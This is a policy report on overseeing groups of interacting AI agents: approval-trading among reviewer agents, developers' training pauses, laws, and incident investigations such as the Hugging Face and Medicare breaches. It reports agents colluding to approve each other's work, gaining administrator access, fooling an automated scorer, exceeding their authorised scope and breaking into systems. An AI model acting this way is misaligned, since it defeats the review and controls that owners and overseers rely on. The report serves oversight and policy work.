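If nobody checks, p is zero and the agents always gain by trading approvals. If c is 1, b is 4 and someone checks 5% of approvals, the loss must be more than 100 to deter trading. Agents may trade without having worked this out. A model that has learned to finish its tasks quickly may find that exchanging approvals gets its change merged.

The server could make trading harder by choosing the reviewer at random. With 300 agents, a given partner would be the reviewer only once in 299 times. That would break up private deals, but not a general habit of approving everything, which could spread by example. A reviewer that runs a different model, or earns credit for the faults it finds, would have less reason to approve everything. The server can also run its own tests before it accepts a change, and people can check a sample. In experiments by Du and colleagues, agents did better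 work when software enforced their rules than when they could only read the rules.

One refused attempt does not prove that a server is secure. OpenAI's package server also had access controls, and agents gained administrator access to it in July. An enforced limit has the advantage that engineers can look for its flaws and repair them. A rule that depends on the agents' good conduct fails as soon as they have a reason to break it, even if the software has no flaws.

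### Pauses and withheld releases

When developers were unsure that their safeguards would hold, they sometimes stopped work. OpenAI did so three times in 2026:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then cleared other jobs one at a time. Many involving Astra were still paused on 18 August |
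| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | It restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| September, after a model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models, and other work in which they used tools | It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days |

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it responded more directly to the dangers of self-chosen tasks than the training pauses did, because the decision concerned the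 model's behaviour and not only OpenAI's ability to contain it.

The pauses were short but led to real changes. During the first, OpenAI had to examine each kind of research job separately, and by the time the third ended it had moved training offline. The pauses also show the limits of acting alone, because each company chose when to stop, which work to exempt and what evidence was enough to start again. OpenAI sensibly gave its safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new environments, but outsiders could not check whether the rest was ready. Some of this has become more formal. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of its safety measures under an EU code of practice.

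### Wider use, with new limits at the top

Agents are becoming more available and more independent while their developers restrict the most capable ones. Super-Agent is free and open source, so DeepSeek could not recall every copy if it turned out to be unsafe. OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and use apps for their owners, but it blocks models from the live internet during training and most evaluations. It plans to keep doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and has not said what those safeguards would be.

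There is good reason to be stricter with unfinished models because, as OpenAI notes, they may not have completed their safety training, and because developers deliberately test how much harm they can do. A customer's agent, by contrast, runs a finished model with its safeguards switched on.

But a model trained offline may encounter live websites and other people's agents for the first time when customers start to use it. Stored pages do not change in response to an agent's actions, and they contain no strangers offering help in exchange for a password. Developers can simulate such encounters, and OpenAI's environment includes simulated websites. How well this prepares an agent depends on whether the developer thought of the right encounters, and OpenAI had not planned for the message boards of 2026. A gradual release, in which the agent starts with few permissions and a person reads its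 records before it gets more, would catch some of what the simulation left out. DeepSeek already recommends something similar to teams that install Super-Agent, though only for deciding which requests the agent should accept.

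## What governments and outside investigators ask for

When OpenAI or Anthropic tightens its safeguards, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's claim that they work. Governments and independent investigators want to check for themselves, but how much they can check depends partly on who owns the agents. The framework from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources is organised around this problem. Gradient Institute wrote it, and the Australian AI Safety Institute released it in August 2026.

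### One purchase in three settings

The framework sorts systems by the rules that any two interacting agents are certain to share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules that they negotiate or that a marketplace sets. In an "open environment", such as the public web, no authority covers everyone.

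| | One organisation | Organisations with shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The organisation | The members together, or the marketplace | Each owner, for its own agent only |
| Who can read the records | The organisation, for every agent | Each member, for its own agents, unless the agreement requires sharing | Each owner, for its own agent only |
| Who can stop an agent | The organisation | The agent's owner, or a marketplace that suspends it from trading | The agent's owner, whom others may be unable to identify |
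| Controls that stop working | Human review of every action, and tests of one agent at a time | Reversing a deal alone, or tracing a fault through one's own logs | Shared identity checks, monitoring of the whole group and a central way to halt trading |

In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

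If the seller's agent belonged to another department of the same company, the mistake would be easy to fix. The company could read both agents' logs, cancel the order and make its agents recheck their authority before every important action. The framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity and making sure shutting down an orchestrator shuts down its subagents. But controlling every agent helps only if the organisation knows what its agents are doing, as OpenAI's slow response to the July attack showed.

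In the framework's example, the buyer and seller are separate companies in an online marketplace, and the seller may already have shipped the goods. The buyer can't cancel alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have prevented this by having both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format, or by allowing a cooling-off period before the deal became final. It could also require members to sign their agents' records, so that an investigator could combine both sides' records of the negotiation. Even then, the two companies might understand a term such as "authorise payment" differently, so the framework calls for them to agree on definitions beforehand.

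If the agent finds the seller on the open web, there may be no dispute process, and the seller's reputation may come from dozens of false identities that one agent has registered to praise itself. The buyer can still control its own agent, so rechecking the spending limit would work as well as before. Under the framework, the buyer can either restrict the agent to a narrow job, such as comparing prices, or let it do more but only through services that verify the other party. Some of these services already exist for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase, but it would not tell them that the buyer had lowered the limit.

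An organisation can be in a riskier setting than it thinks. A shop may control every agent on its side and design its customer service agent to serve people, but a customer can send an agent instead. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, advises organisations to assume that their agent might be attacked or manipulated whenever it connects to anonymous people or their agents.

The framework's claims about open environments are more tentative than those about the other two, and it describes parts of that chapter as exploring what could happen rather than forecasting it. Some evidence supports the chapter, though. One risk assessment the framework cites found 506 prompt injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours. The UK AI Security Institute found that the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, so agents increasingly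 depend on software that other agents wrote.

Several of the missing controls need an institution that does not exist. There are technical standards for agents' identities, but no widely trusted body issues those identities. The framework compares this to web encryption, which became nearly universal after the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates. It also finds that no single operator could halt a failure spreading across several platforms, and that an operator who tried might lack legal protection for the interruption. The framework describes these gaps for policymakers but does not recommend laws to fill them.

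### What the law already requires

The main AI safety laws place duties on companies that develop models. They use the number of mathematical operations used to train a model as the measure of which models need the most attention.

| Law | When its duties apply | Threshold | How it treats agents that interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | The Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | Developers must assess systemic risks, which can include interaction |
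| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No separate duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | No separate duty |

The EU comes closest to covering groups of agents. The introduction to the EU AI Act mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use" as a possible source of systemic risk. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance also lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies they should consider. Both documents address what one developer's model might do, and neither makes anyone responsible for overseeing a group whose members come from several developers.

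California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. Whether it does is debatable, because METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. New York will require reports within 72 hours, but only for incidents that meet the legal definition.

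Neither company in the server purchase develops advanced models, so these duties would not apply to them. They would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law and on whatever the marketplace required.

The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed, and the accord avoids disputes over computing thresholds because it has none. But a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The day after the signing, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),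 the US consumer protection agency, was investigating some of the signatories.

### What an independent investigation would need

Under reporting laws, a government learns that something went wrong, but the report may not explain why. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation in depth.

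According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. It also wants them to find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

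The Hugging Face investigation, which followed within a month, fell well short of this:

| METR's proposal for a full investigation | What investigators had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI |
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model that about 95% of the attacking agents ran |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity, by the third visit |
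| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | No investigation of the model's training |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None |

Lacking access to the model is a bigger problem for investigators than lacking transcripts. A transcript can show that an agent accepted a dangerous task from another agent, but investigators have to run the model again to find out whether it would have taken on the task by itself or with a different prompt. Anthropic replayed its own incidents with small changes to the prompt, which let it distinguish a careless assumption from a determination to continue.

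Critics argue that OpenAI's terms were too restrictive for the investigation to count as independent. The company chose the period and the questions, could remove information from the report, and could decline to invite the same people next time. Some want investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate an accident.

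The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main motive despite the terms, and OpenAI let them return for more data. Both are good reasons to trust much of the report. But the criticism of what OpenAI put off limits still applies, because nobody outside the company can tell what a wider investigation would have found.

Developers reasonably worry about wider access, since thieves would value a copy of an unreleased model or its training data. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators could avoid some of this risk by running the models on the developer's own computers, as long as the developer could not choose which experiments they ran.

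Investigations also depend on someone keeping the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing reporting systems rely largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browsing history. Both can contain private data, so a law requiring companies to hand them over would also have to limit who can read them. If an incident involved agents with different owners, investigators would need these records from each owner.

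### Official inquiries in Australia and the United States

Australia has gone furthest in turning a single incident into proposals for law. A parliamentary committee on AI, supported by both main parties, was already at work when OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in October. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said the company had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, and offered this as evidence that its monitoring had improved.

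On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wants independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report on safety findings and incidents. It also wants security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Experts already inside a company could start work before evidence disappeared, which METR's staff could not do. Australia has less power to insist on this than the United States, because the companies are American and can train their models elsewhere.

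The government held a separate rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which it published on 10 November without the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although press reports described mandatory reporting as settled. The announcement did not set a deadline or define when a model is out of control. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the government also plans a new regulator with power to test models and impose large penalties. Companies that report promptly should get some protection, which gives them a reason not to hide an incident.

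The review also proposes a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* says it would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm, which would be very hard to prove when an agent chose the action itself. But the offence depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable steps", and a court might struggle to decide that for behaviour the developer had never seen before.

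Nobody is likely to face charges over the Medicare case. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, while the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts, released in November, that reveal delays and worries inside the government as well. In December 2026, Australia had recommendations but no new law, though the minister responsible had hoped to introduce safety legislation before the end of the year and pass it in early 2027.

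US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the attack and similar behaviour across the industry.

The FTC can demand records that METR could only request. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. But its inquiry is narrower than METR's because it is looking for violations of consumer protection law. It may examine whether a company's marketing matched its safeguards without ever needing to find out why hundreds of agents followed one another. The subpoenas are an early step, not a finding against either company. Engadget's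 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, also under consumer protection laws.

### Who pays when several owners' agents cause harm

In the server purchase, the buyer would probably have to honour the deal. Australia's Electronic Transactions Act does not let a party escape a contract merely because two automated systems made it without human review. The seller could also argue that it could not have known about the lower limit. The buyer's best defence would be a marketplace rule that required confirmation.

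Dividing the cost is harder when two agents harm someone else. Suppose the history society's agent persuades the hall's booking agent to cancel a couple's wedding to make room for the canal conference, and the couple loses £3,000. A court finds the hall 60% responsible and the society 40%, but the hall has gone bankrupt. Under joint liability, which many legal systems use when several parties cause the same damage, the couple can recover the full £3,000 from the society. If each party owes only its own share, the couple gets £1,200. Joint liability protects victims better and gives owners a reason to be careful about which other agents their own agents deal with, but it can leave a small society paying for a mistake that was mostly someone else's.

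The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage from a defective product. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It protects people who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. A business that loses money because of a miscommunication between two agents would have to rely on contract or negligence law instead.

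Negligence law works poorly when no single owner was careless. In Anthropic's test with the flooded queue, each agent made an ordinary attempt to get its job accepted, and the attempts together caused the harm. If the agents had belonged to thirty companies, a victim would have had to show that each company should have foreseen what the other twenty-nine would do. If all thirty used the same model, the victim might do better to sue its developer, but the developer could reply that the owners had chosen the instructions and the tools. Courts have few cases on how to divide responsibility between a model's developer, the company that built the scaffold and the agent's owner. Australia's proposed offence would not settle this, because it focuses on the developer.

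Owners can settle some of these questions in advance. The Australian framework suggests that organisations with shared rules should agree on how to resolve disputes and divide liability, and should name a person accountable for each agent. Victims who never signed such an agreement keep their claims, however the owners divide the damages. In an open environment there may be no agreement, and a victim who cannot find out who ran one of the agents can sue only the owners they can identify.
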